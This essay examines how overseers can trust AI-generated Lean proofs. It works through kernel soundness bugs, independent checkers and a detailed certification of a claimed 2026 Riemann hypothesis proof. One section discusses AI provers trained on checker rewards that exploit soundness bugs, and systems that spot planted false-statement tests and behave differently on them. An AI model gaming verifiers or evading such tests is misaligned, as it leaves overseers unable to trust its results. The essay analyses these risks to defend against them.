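Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to AI-generated proofs and ask who checks the checker. They claim that anyone who accepts a Lean proof from an AI system has to trust the system's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler, the kernel and the operating system. They also cite a 1984 lecture in which Ken Thompson showed that reading a program's source code is not enough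 to establish that the program is safe, because the compiler could secretly insert malicious code.

Their most serious warning is that one false lemma in a shared library would let anyone prove anything, and every theorem that depended on it would become suspect. If AI systems add millions of lemmas that nobody reads, a false one could go unnoticed for a long time.

Part of this criticism is mistaken. The kernel checks the proof whatever its origin, so an overseer doesn't have to trust the AI system's reasoning, and the translation into Lean matters only where it affects the statement. DeMillo and Lipton also attribute the Collatz episode to blind spots that Lean and nanoda shared, but the postmortem found two unrelated bugs. A better example would have been the August bug for which nanoda accepted the same false proof. They are right, though, that the Lean website's claim of "absolute correctness"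 is too strong.

One option is to use several checkers, but this helps only to the extent that they are independent. Nanoda doesn't run on Lean's software. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel in the Collatz episode because its developers had ported that part of the code from the official version.

A second approach is to prove that a checker is correct, as researchers have done for the kernel of HOL Light. Kumar co-wrote Candle, another verified checker, and he used the Collatz "disproof" partly to promote his company, which uses Candle. Mario Carneiro and others are working on a proof for lean4lean but have yet to cover the kind of definition involved in the Collatz bug.

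Such a proof doesn't end the regress completely, since some program has to check it. Also, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of the usual kind can't prove its own consistency. A proof within the system can show that a checker follows the rules, but showing that the rules never lead to a contradiction takes stronger assumptions. In practice, proving that the checker follows the rules would already help a great deal. The Collatz bug, for example, was a failure to follow Lean's rules rather than a flaw in them.

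The third reply, which I find the most persuasive, is that once someone publicly fixes a soundness bug in a checker, anyone can quickly re-check every exported proof, including all of mathlib. A false lemma that relied on the bug would then fail, along with everything built on it. By contrast, when referees miss an error, someone who knows the subject has to find it in that particular paper. Re-checking limits the damage that DeMillo and Lipton fear, but only after somebody has found and reported the bug.

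### When the prover is selected for passing the check

A mathematician's honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger a soundness bug. The Collatz bug, for instance, could be reached only through a program that sent an unusual definition directly to the kernel. But an AI system that tries many approaches and keeps whatever the checker accepts will keep an exploit as readily as a proof. Using the checker's verdict as a training reward may also make the system better at finding exploits.

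Suppose an AI system finds a real proof for one in every 100 problems it attempts, and an exploit that nobody notices for one in every 10,000. About 1% of its accepted proofs are then false. On harder problems, it might find a real proof only once in 10,000 attempts. If it still finds unnoticed exploits at the same rate, half of its accepted proofs are false, even though the checker hasn't changed. An overseer should therefore be most careful with the results that would be most impressive if true.

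A second checker also gives less protection against deliberate exploits than against accidents. If two checkers each accepted a false proof once in a million times, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept the same false proof only once in a trillion times. That calculation is reasonable for accidents but not for a proof that someone has built to exploit a bug in each checker, as Kumar's was. A checker is more useful if the AI system had no chance to test its proofs against it and adapt.

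Experts disagree about how serious the danger is. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), two specialists who sign as Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether a false AI-generated proof of a significant result will fool people within a year. To count, the proof must pass Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must discuss it publicly without anyone exposing the flaw for 48 hours. The flaw can be either a bug or a subtly wrong statement.

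Max is betting that it will happen. He argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, consistently produces models that cheat, and that Lean is an obvious place to use it. He points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company was looking for all the bugs it reported, or whether its models came across some of them while trying to earn a reward.

Thomas, who writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, expects more bugs and more cheating but thinks that people will catch them in time. An exploit usually needs strange code, and the exported file has to contain whatever makes the kernel accept an invalid proof. Investigators can examine that file safely with as many tools as they like. For example, if they print the faulty definition from the Collatz "disproof" as ordinary Lean code and read it back in, Lean reports an error before the definition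 reaches the kernel. Thomas worries most about size, because a small exploit would be much harder to find in a proof of 100 million lines.

Thomas's argument is strong for bugs like the Collatz one, which require a malformed definition. It is weaker for faults in memory or arithmetic, where the definitions might look normal and only the calculation goes wrong. Running a checker that shares as little software as possible with Lean is a better defence against those faults than inspecting the file.

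A soundness bug that lets someone prove "false" also lets them prove statements that everyone knows are wrong. Developers can mix known falsehoods into the problems they give an AI system, and any accepted proof of one reveals either a bug or a mistake in how the falsehood was stated. A system that recognised these tests could avoid exploiting a bug on them, so passing them is only weak evidence of honesty.

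The amount of checking needed depends on who wrote the proof and what is at stake. Compiling the project and listing the axioms is usually enough for a colleague's lemma. For an AI system's proof of a famous conjecture, the overseer should use Comparator with a trusted statement, run current versions of several independent checkers, and keep the exported file so that anyone can check it again when the next bug is found.

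## A complete case: certifying the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026

The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs, and its zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that every zero other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part 1/2.

If the Riemann hypothesis is true, it limits the error in a formula of Carl Friedrich Gauss's for counting primes. The formula predicts about 78,627 primes below a million, and there are 78,498, according to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. The error is 129. Under the hypothesis, the error for primes up to x is always less than √x · log x / (8π) once x reaches 2,657. For a million, this limit is about 550.

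Alpöge worked on the proof with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November 2026, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). He released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no paper. He described a machine-written version of more than 250,000 pages as too unreadable to post. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later apologised for a joke about that figure, so the figure may not mean much. He warned in a footnote to his four-page announcement that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense".

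An overseer had good reason to be sceptical. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year, and that almost all of them are wrong. On the day of the release, the Hindustan Times expected that checking the code could take weeks (*Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*).

### The statement, line by line

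Two short modules contain the whole claim, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the project. `Statements.lean` defines four propositions about zeta-like functions. `Main.lean` proves those four and `RiemannHypothesis`, a proposition defined in mathlib. The other 175,185 modules support these proofs.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, reproduces mathlib's definition in his public log of the checks. The version below has different variable names and uses arrows for "implies", but Lean treats it as the same statement:

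```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ z : ℂ,
    riemannZeta z = 0 →
    (¬∃ k : ℕ, z = -2 * (k + 1)) →
    z ≠ 1 →
    z.re = 1 / 2
```

1. The first line gives a name to a proposition (`Prop`) without claiming that it is true. The claim is in `Main.lean`, where a theorem has this proposition as its statement.
2. The proposition is about every complex number z.
3. It assumes that the zeta function is zero at z.
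4. It also assumes that z is not −2(k + 1) for any natural number k. Natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so this leaves out −2, −4, −6 and so on.
5. It leaves out z = 1, where the zeta function is undefined in ordinary mathematics. Lean needs some value there, and mathlib's is about −0.98. Since this isn't zero, the condition changes nothing, but readers don't have to know that.
6. The conclusion is that the real part of z is 1/2. Because `z.re` is a real number, Lean treats 1/2 as a fraction. With natural numbers, 1/2 would be 0.

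Only the name `riemannZeta` needs further checking. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they developed this part of mathlib. A reader can confirm that `riemannZeta` is the right function without following its construction. Mathlib contains proofs that `riemannZeta s` equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that the function is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Away from 1, only Riemann's function has both properties. Loeffler and Stoll also used the library's zeta-like functions to prove a classical theorem of Dirichlet about primes, which would have been difficult with a wrong definition.

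According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Sutherland also checked after the release whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This test is most useful when the equivalent statement mentions only whole numbers, because a reader can then understand the result without relying on the definition of `riemannZeta`.

### One day of checking

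Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard published a list of questions to ask about any proof that comes with Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove the stated theorem, and does it exploit a bug in the kernel? The Lean and Mathlib communities used this list, so nobody could accuse them of choosing easy tests after seeing the proof.

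Sutherland completed most of his checks on the day of the release. He records them in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

| Check | Result | Finished on 20 November (UTC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors | 16:43 |
| List the axioms behind the five theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms | Not given |
| Compare the project's copy of mathlib with the official one | All 8,322 files identical | Not given |
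| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | No rejections | About 18:17 |
| Run nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads | 19:05 |
| Run con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted after 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads | 21:19 |
| Use con-leche to compare the five theorems with trusted statements | All five match | 21:19 |
| Run lean4lean on every compiled module | All accepted | About 21:55 |

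The exported proof is 61.6 gigabytes, about ten times the size of mathlib. The trusted statements came from a challenge file that imports only mathlib.

Some entries in the log look like failures but aren't. Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default limit on computation steps and passed when Sutherland raised the limit. The older version of con-leche that came with Lean and a related checker, con-ron, gave no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche did support it. An overseer has to distinguish "this program can't process the proof" from "this proof is invalid", and the log has enough detail for that.

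Unlike the other checkers in the table, Con-leche has a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem, assuming set theory is consistent. This proof largely removes the worry that the AI system had found a new soundness bug or that Lean's logic itself had a flaw.

The checker was ready only just in time. Its creator, Joachim Breitner, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that the summer's kernel bugs prompted him to start during his parental leave. On 30 July he asked Claude to help build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it went along. That checker handled a sizeable part of mathlib but was too slow, so he abandoned it. He kept one by-product, a tool that rebuilds Lean's complicated type definitions from a few basic ones, and describes it as a crucial step towards con-leche.

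Other people repeated the checks. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, searched all the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. He then compiled the project, listed the axioms, replayed the modules through Lean's kernel and ran nanoda, finishing without errors by 21 November. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement saying that dozens of people had reported that the code compiled and produced the same export, and that the communities had "full confidence" in the proof. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints the statement.

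*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on 22 November Sutherland was still waiting for Lean's standard kernel to process the full export and for an end-to-end run of Comparator to finish. The joint statement already listed that kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export, so presumably someone else's run had finished earlier. The delay matters little, since Lean's kernel had accepted every module in the replay.

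Both Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run their checks. The agent only ran other programs, so nobody has to rely on its opinion. Relying on it would be a serious problem, because the author would in effect be marking its own work. Sutherland published the export, the logs and the commands for repeating his checks, and someone with a large enough computer can run con-leche in under four minutes without using an AI system.

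Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. This is nearly right, but the definition in mathlib could also be wrong, even though many experts have examined it.

### What the certifiers did not have to follow

The outline of the argument was available on the first day. Bartosz Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps.

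The proof starts from a weighted sum over the powers of primes up to x, minus its expected value. If the hypothesis is true, this difference is at most about √x. A zero with real part θ greater than 1/2 would make the difference fluctuate by about x^θ, which is much larger.

The first and hardest step puts an upper limit of roughly √x on certain combinations of these sums. It proves this only on some intervals from Y to Y^(3/2), but there are such intervals beyond any given point. The second step shows that this rules out every zero with real part greater than 1/2. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function, which pairs each remaining zero s with another at 1 − s. A zero to the left of the line would have a partner to the right, where there are none, so all the remaining zeros are on the line.

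Most of the new ideas are in the first step, which uses chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. In the announcement, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that a chain should have about √x links. He expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

The certifiers didn't need any of this. A volunteer could compile the modules and run nanoda without knowing what a theta lift is, and the verdict would be the same even if Naskręcki's outline were mistaken. They also didn't judge whether Alpöge had explained the proof well enough, and some mathematicians thought he had not. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Andrew Granville, who called the release "garbled", and Brian Conrad, who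 found it outrageous to publish a proof without fully understanding it.

Datta reports that Alpöge's announcement prompted another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, to release his own incomplete proof. Later that day, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted the 940-page draft, which Masullo had written without AI assistance. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Understanding AI later reported that mathematicians were still working through it, while the far longer Lean proof already had its certificate. The comparison is a little unfair to traditional refereeing because Masullo's draft was unfinished. Still, people had to read his argument to judge it, which was not necessary for Alpöge's.

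### Shorter proofs and first explanations

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a new version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. They also posted a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Both prove the same five theorems, with identical statements, so nobody had to reread the statements.

Rubinstein describes his check of the 76,000-line edition in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In a five-hour run on 26 November, Comparator confirmed that the five theorems matched the trusted statements, and six kernels accepted the proof. His university's computers did not allow Comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland's runs with the sandbox gave the same result. The short version also makes it harder to believe that the proof depends on an obscure exploit, because there is much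 less code to hide one in.

The written explanations are less complete. Rubinstein posted a 164-page draft on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and a few estimates. It reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A referee could not accept the draft as a proof, even though the theorem already had a machine-checked proof.

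Two longer expositions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, try to reconstruct the argument in ordinary mathematical language. AI systems wrote much of both, and by 1 December, when Root.cz published *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, no independent person had reviewed either in full. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, posted a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. MeteoWeb says the note explains the main mechanism without the computational detail and is based partly on Sernau's shorter proof and Rubinstein's guide.

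The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not decided whether Alpöge should receive it. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, has said the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The wait gives mathematicians time to find errors, which is much less necessary for a proof that several checkers have accepted. But the prize would also reward a contribution to mathematics, so the institute has to decide how much of that contribution was Alpöge's.

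### Why a day was enough

The people who certified the proof could not have found it themselves, and Alpöge says he could not have produced parts of it without Claude. The certifiers could still establish that the theorem is true, because they could read its short statement and use programs to check everything else. Several conditions made this unusually easy.

Mathlib already had a vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had to examine a new definition of the zeta function. The joint certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis. The other four theorems include a version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. Newspapers often call this version the "generalised Riemann hypothesis", but it does not cover every kind of L-function, as recorded in Sutherland's log. Rubinstein explains on his verification page why the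 five formal statements express the intended theorems.

The checkers were ready too, because developers had responded to the summer's soundness bugs by repairing Lean's kernel, improving the independent checkers and writing con-leche. If the same proof had appeared in July, the overseers would have had weaker tools and more reason to worry about a hidden exploit.

Public attention also helped by drawing dozens of people who volunteered their time and computers. Repeating the Comparator run takes roughly 100 gigabytes of memory, according to Sutherland's instructions. Few new theorems attract that much help, although a proof of ordinary length needs far less computing.

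An extension of the result had fewer of these advantages. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had adapted the method to Dedekind zeta functions, which play the same role for certain larger number systems as Riemann's does for the whole numbers. Root.cz reports that an independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiles and depends on three additional axioms, which stand for published theorems. Someone still had to compare each axiom with the theorem it is supposed to represent.

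## Relating the certified proof to the written argument and to understanding

Alpöge released Lean code without a paper, so the people who certified his proof had only the code to judge. More often, an AI company publishes a paper and Lean code together. The code confirms only the theorem, though readers assume it also confirms the rest of the paper. The paper's argument may differ from the code's and may be wrong.

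### Why the two proofs can differ

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes how an AI system typically turns a written proof into Lean. The system starts with a formal statement that people trust and a written proof of it. It then writes a Lean proof, using the written one as a guide. Whenever Lean reports an error, the system revises its proof, and it stops as soon as Lean accepts one.

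Nothing in this loop compares the accepted proof with the written one. If a written step is false, Lean rejects every literal translation of it, so the loop can end only when the system repairs the step or finds a way around it. If a step is correct but awkward to formalise, the system can finish sooner by switching to an easier argument.

Bastounis and his co-authors tried this with ChatGPT. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They supplied a deliberately bad proof, which factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and adds that both factors are nonnegative for these x. Both claims are false. At x = 0 the polynomial is 1 but the product is −1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. They asked for this argument in Lean, and the model returned a correct proof based on the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A proof of that kind is short:

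```lean
example (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have key : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [key]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The tactic `ring` proves algebraic identities, so it would fail on the original factorisation, which is incorrect. With the correct factorisation, the last line needs only that a square and x + 1 are both nonnegative. The theorem now has a valid proof, but the written proof still contains the error.

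A correct proof can also change during formalization. Another of their examples states that if A is a symmetric real matrix, the diagonal entries of A² have a nonnegative sum. The written proof changes coordinates so that A becomes diagonal, which turns the sum into a sum of squared eigenvalues. ChatGPT was given this proof, but its Lean version uses a different and arguably better argument. It keeps the original coordinates and writes the sum as the sum of all the products a_ij · a_ji, which are squares because a_ij = a_ji.

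Human teams change proofs too, as the Liquid Tensor and Kepler teams did, but those teams knew what they had changed and told their readers.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced its proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalising and checking it took another 17 hours. OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a repository of Lean code, which it described as a formalisation of the paper's results.

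Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that they disagree in at least two places.

The first is Lemma 8.6, which concerns the equation Nφ = F. F is a smooth function of two variables that repeats with period 1 in each and averages to zero, and N is the derivative in the direction (√2 − 1, 1). According to the paper, bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of F give a bound on the first m derivatives of the solution φ. The corresponding Lean theorem requires bounds on the first m + 5 derivatives of F.

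The paper's number comes from a short calculation. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂), and |k| is the size of the pair.

- Solving the equation means dividing each wave by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. That number can be small, but only about as small as 1/|k|, so the division enlarges a wave by a factor of |k| at most, up to a constant.
- Taking m derivatives enlarges it by a further |k|^m.
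- If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4).

Together, these leave waves of size at most 1/|k|³. The number of pairs at distance about r from the origin is proportional to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r · 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite. With m + 3 derivatives, it would behave like the sum of 1/r, which is infinite.

The Lean proof uses an auxiliary lemma that requires waves of size 1/|k|⁴, which needs one more derivative. The paper's bound therefore looks right, and the Lean bound is cruder. The cruder bound was evidently sufficient, because Lean accepted the whole proof, and similar estimates elsewhere in the code also use m + 5.

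The other mismatch goes deeper. To show that two solutions must be identical, the paper looks at the difference between their velocities and bounds the effect of the pressure near the edge of a ball of radius R. Let B measure the size of the velocity difference in that region, let A measure how sharply it varies, and let C be a constant. The two bounds are:

- Paper: (C/R) · ((B + 1)·√B + R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4))
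- Lean: C · ((√B + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4))

When the brackets in the paper's bound and the Lean bound are multiplied out, the last terms agree but the first terms differ, and eliminating A from the Lean bound is not enough to obtain the paper's bound.

The difference arises because the proofs use different bounds on the Riesz transform, the operation through which both express the pressure. The paper cites a theorem that limits how much this operation can enlarge a function's L^(3/2) norm, a measure of its size. The Lean proof uses only the much easier bound for the L² norm, together with a Sobolev inequality that bounds a function by its derivative, which introduces A. Presumably the AI system found this easier than formalising the cited theorem.

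Neither mismatch shows that the paper is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about its correctness, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Their objection concerns the steps in between. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That is plausible, but it would mean that only one of the two proofs is certified.

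This is a risk for mathematicians who want to reuse something from the paper, but not for readers who only want to know whether blow-up can happen. Anyone who cites Lemma 8.6 with m + 4 derivatives is relying on a claim that Lean has not checked, even though it appears in a paper with a "verified" result. This will come up regularly, because mathematicians often read papers for parts they can use rather than for the main result.

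Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking, and that OpenAI has confirmed it. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about the two passages, it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes. They had told the model where to look and what they suspected, so this is weak evidence that it would find such mismatches unaided, but it does suggest that a reader who already suspects one can get help quickly.

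Developers could also make the loop stricter by having someone write formal statements of all the numbered lemmas in a paper before the AI system starts, as in a blueprint, and requiring the system to prove each one. The system could then no longer replace m + 4 with m + 5. It could still change the argument inside a lemma, but someone who cites the lemma rarely depends on that argument. However, somebody would have to check more formal statements against the paper.

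### How hard faithful translation is

Proving a given statement by any route is easier than translating a whole text so that every definition, lemma and argument keeps its meaning. Meta attempted the harder task in the spring of 2026 and announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Lean users soon disputed this claim. One of them, Jack McCarthy, examined a book in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalised, and he could not find one of these without a fatal error. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mainly with other AI systems.

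Bastounis and colleagues argue that the difficulty is fundamental and prove a theorem to support this. Their example is a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For one polynomial p, the author defines n as the least natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

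The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if n exists. If p = x₁ + x₂ − n, then every n has a solution, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so no n fits the definition and r is undefined. An AI system could still produce Lean code that compiles. Lean's function `sInf` returns the least element of a set of natural numbers but returns 0 if the set is empty, much as division by zero returns 0 in Lean. The code would silently set n = 0 and r = 1, then prove the identity.

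A faithful translator would therefore have to work out whether n exists. The theorem shows that no program can do this for every polynomial in the list when k is at least 9, even with a hypothetical device that solves the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops.

The proof turns programs into polynomials, using a theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970. For any program, one can construct a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. Nine unknowns are enough. There is therefore a least n without a solution exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. With the magic device, one could test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on until finding such an input, but if the program stops on every input, the search never ends. This is only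 the intuition, but a standard result in computability theory confirms that no other way of using the device would work. By adding further layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition, the researchers obtain problems that remain unsolvable with ever stronger devices. They conclude that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem".

This implies much less about ordinary papers than it seems to. The theorem shows that no single program can give the right answer for every polynomial in an infinite family, but any particular case may still be easy, as x₁ + x₂ − n was. Finding proofs is also undecidable in general, yet AI systems have proved famous theorems.

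The theorem also assumes that the translator must always return either a faithful translation or the verdict that none exists. It doesn't apply to a translator that may return "I can't tell whether n exists." A good referee would respond the same way, because an author who defines the least number with some property should give the reader a reason to think there is one. Lean can enforce this requirement, since its function `Nat.find` returns the least number with a property only if the user supplies a proof that such a number exists, and checking a supplied proof is easy.

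The theorem also doesn't explain what went wrong in the Navier–Stokes case, since neither mismatch involved an undefined object. The AI system changed a bound and an argument because its proof had to pass Lean's checks and nobody required it to follow the paper. The critique's worked comparisons are much stronger than its theorem.

### Three papers and a sign error

The Navier–Stokes paper may well be correct, but a month later OpenAI had to withdraw three incorrect papers. They were among the 722 manuscripts it released on 6 October, which Buzzard later examined for missing theorems, and it withdrew them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended.

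OpenAI withdrew three papers and revised 14 more, repairing proofs and clarifying hypotheses, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider such repairs normal in research mathematics (*On mass-produced math*, 2026). Accounts differ on who found the errors. OpenAI said an internal audit found them, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

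A kernel catches a wrong sign that a tired reader can miss. Only about 42% of the main results came with Lean code, and Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced those first. That would have been sensible, but the loop limits how much it would have helped. If a theorem is true despite a sign error in its paper, an AI system can correct the sign while writing the Lean proof, just as ChatGPT corrected the cubic. The theorem is then proved, but the error remains in the paper. If the theorem is false, no Lean proof will appear, which at least warns the reader.

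### What is missing when nobody understands the proof

Even if the paper and the code agree and both are correct, mathematicians may still be dissatisfied. Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). In the same story, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper could help the field after serious rewriting but so far "doesn't teach us much". Both had reason to want more than confirmation that the proof is correct, since understanding better how these equations break down might improve models of turbulence.

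Even OpenAI may have misunderstood its result, though that would not make the certificate less valid. Experts who studied the proof told Scientific American that it does not seem to follow the approach of the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, contrary to OpenAI's account. IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符* reports their conclusion that the company had not fully understood what its model did.

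*On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), by the Fields medallist William Thurston, is the classic account of what such a proof lacks. Thurston thought that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one way to do so. In his view, people were uneasy about the first computer proof of the four-colour theorem because they wanted to know why the theorem was true, and doubts about the proof's correctness played little part.

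Thurston's best evidence was his own career. As a young man he proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a few years, other mathematicians had largely left the subject. He thought good questions remained, but that people left because the answers came in a form they couldn't easily absorb and because many had concluded he would soon solve everything. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching others how he thought about them, and the field grew. This is one man's explanation of his own role in events, so it can't prove much. But AI companies are now doing to many fields at once what Thurston did to foliations. In a September 2026 statement that Bastounis and colleagues quote, 25 Fields medallists warned that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy "fertile ground" for new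 ideas.

The social process that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis described in 1979 spreads understanding as well as trust, because mathematicians learn from a proof when they simplify it, generalise it and connect it to other subjects. DeMillo and his colleagues predicted that nobody would do this with long machine-made verifications, because they are too dull to read.

This social process has serious weaknesses as a way of deciding what is true, and their own paper describes a case. An American group and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs and searched hard for each other's mistakes, but neither group found one. The disagreement lasted until a third proof, from another group, supported one side. A proof assistant would have settled the matter by rejecting at least one of the two original proofs.

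Their prediction about dullness was also only half right. Nobody will read Alpöge's 17 million lines, but within days other people began to shorten and explain the proof. When a committee of physicists released the Lean code for OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, it kept the 1,147-page written proof private. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* reports that within hours other groups had set AI agents to derive written versions from the code. In both cases the social process began after certification, when the truth of the theorem was no longer in doubt.

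Bastounis and colleagues object that a translation from Lean back into English must itself be checked for accuracy, and that someone must also compare it with the original paper. The translation does need checking, because a fluent explanation may misdescribe the code. But the comparison is necessary only for readers who want to salvage the original paper, not for those who just want a readable proof.

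### How belief in a proof forms

Cognitive science offers a way to separate trust in a proof from understanding of it. If each step of a 1,000-step proof has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that every step is right is about 1 in 23,000. Yet mathematicians are often nearly certain of long proofs, usually with good reason.

Scott Viteri and Simon DeDeo propose an explanation in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* (2022). They treat a proof as a network of claims, in which a claim becomes more credible if it follows from credible claims, and also if credible claims follow from it. In a network with many connecting paths, small amounts of support add up. Once trust in the individual steps passes a threshold, belief in the whole proof jumps from doubt to near certainty. Viteri and DeDeo ran this model on 48 proofs formalised in Coq and five that they mapped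 by hand, and found such jumps at realistic error rates.

Doubt can spread through the network in the same way. It spreads less if the proof consists of tightly connected groups of claims with fewer links between the groups, as a proof with good lemmas does. These results come from a simulation, and Viteri and DeDeo did not measure what any mathematician believed.

If the model is roughly right, it explains why unfamiliar AI-written proofs are hard to believe by reading. Readers can use a claim's consequences as support for it only if they already know which consequences are credible. Experts know this about familiar lemmas, but nobody yet knows it about a lemma that an AI system has just invented. A kernel doesn't need this knowledge, because its error rate per step is so close to zero that a long chain remains reliable. A certificate can therefore replace support from consequences as a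 source of confidence. But it can't give readers the connections they would have built while working through the proof, and much of what people call understanding a proof consists of those connections.

### When correctness is enough

For many purposes, nobody needs to understand the proof. One example is Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers, which performs a quick calculation on a number n with a series of smaller numbers, called bases. Eric Bach later showed that if n passes for every base up to 2(ln n)², then n is prime, provided that the Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. For a number of 100 digits, that means at most about 106,000 bases. One of the theorems certified in November proves this assumption, so the test is now known to be right, and programmers can use it without understanding the theta lifts in the proof.

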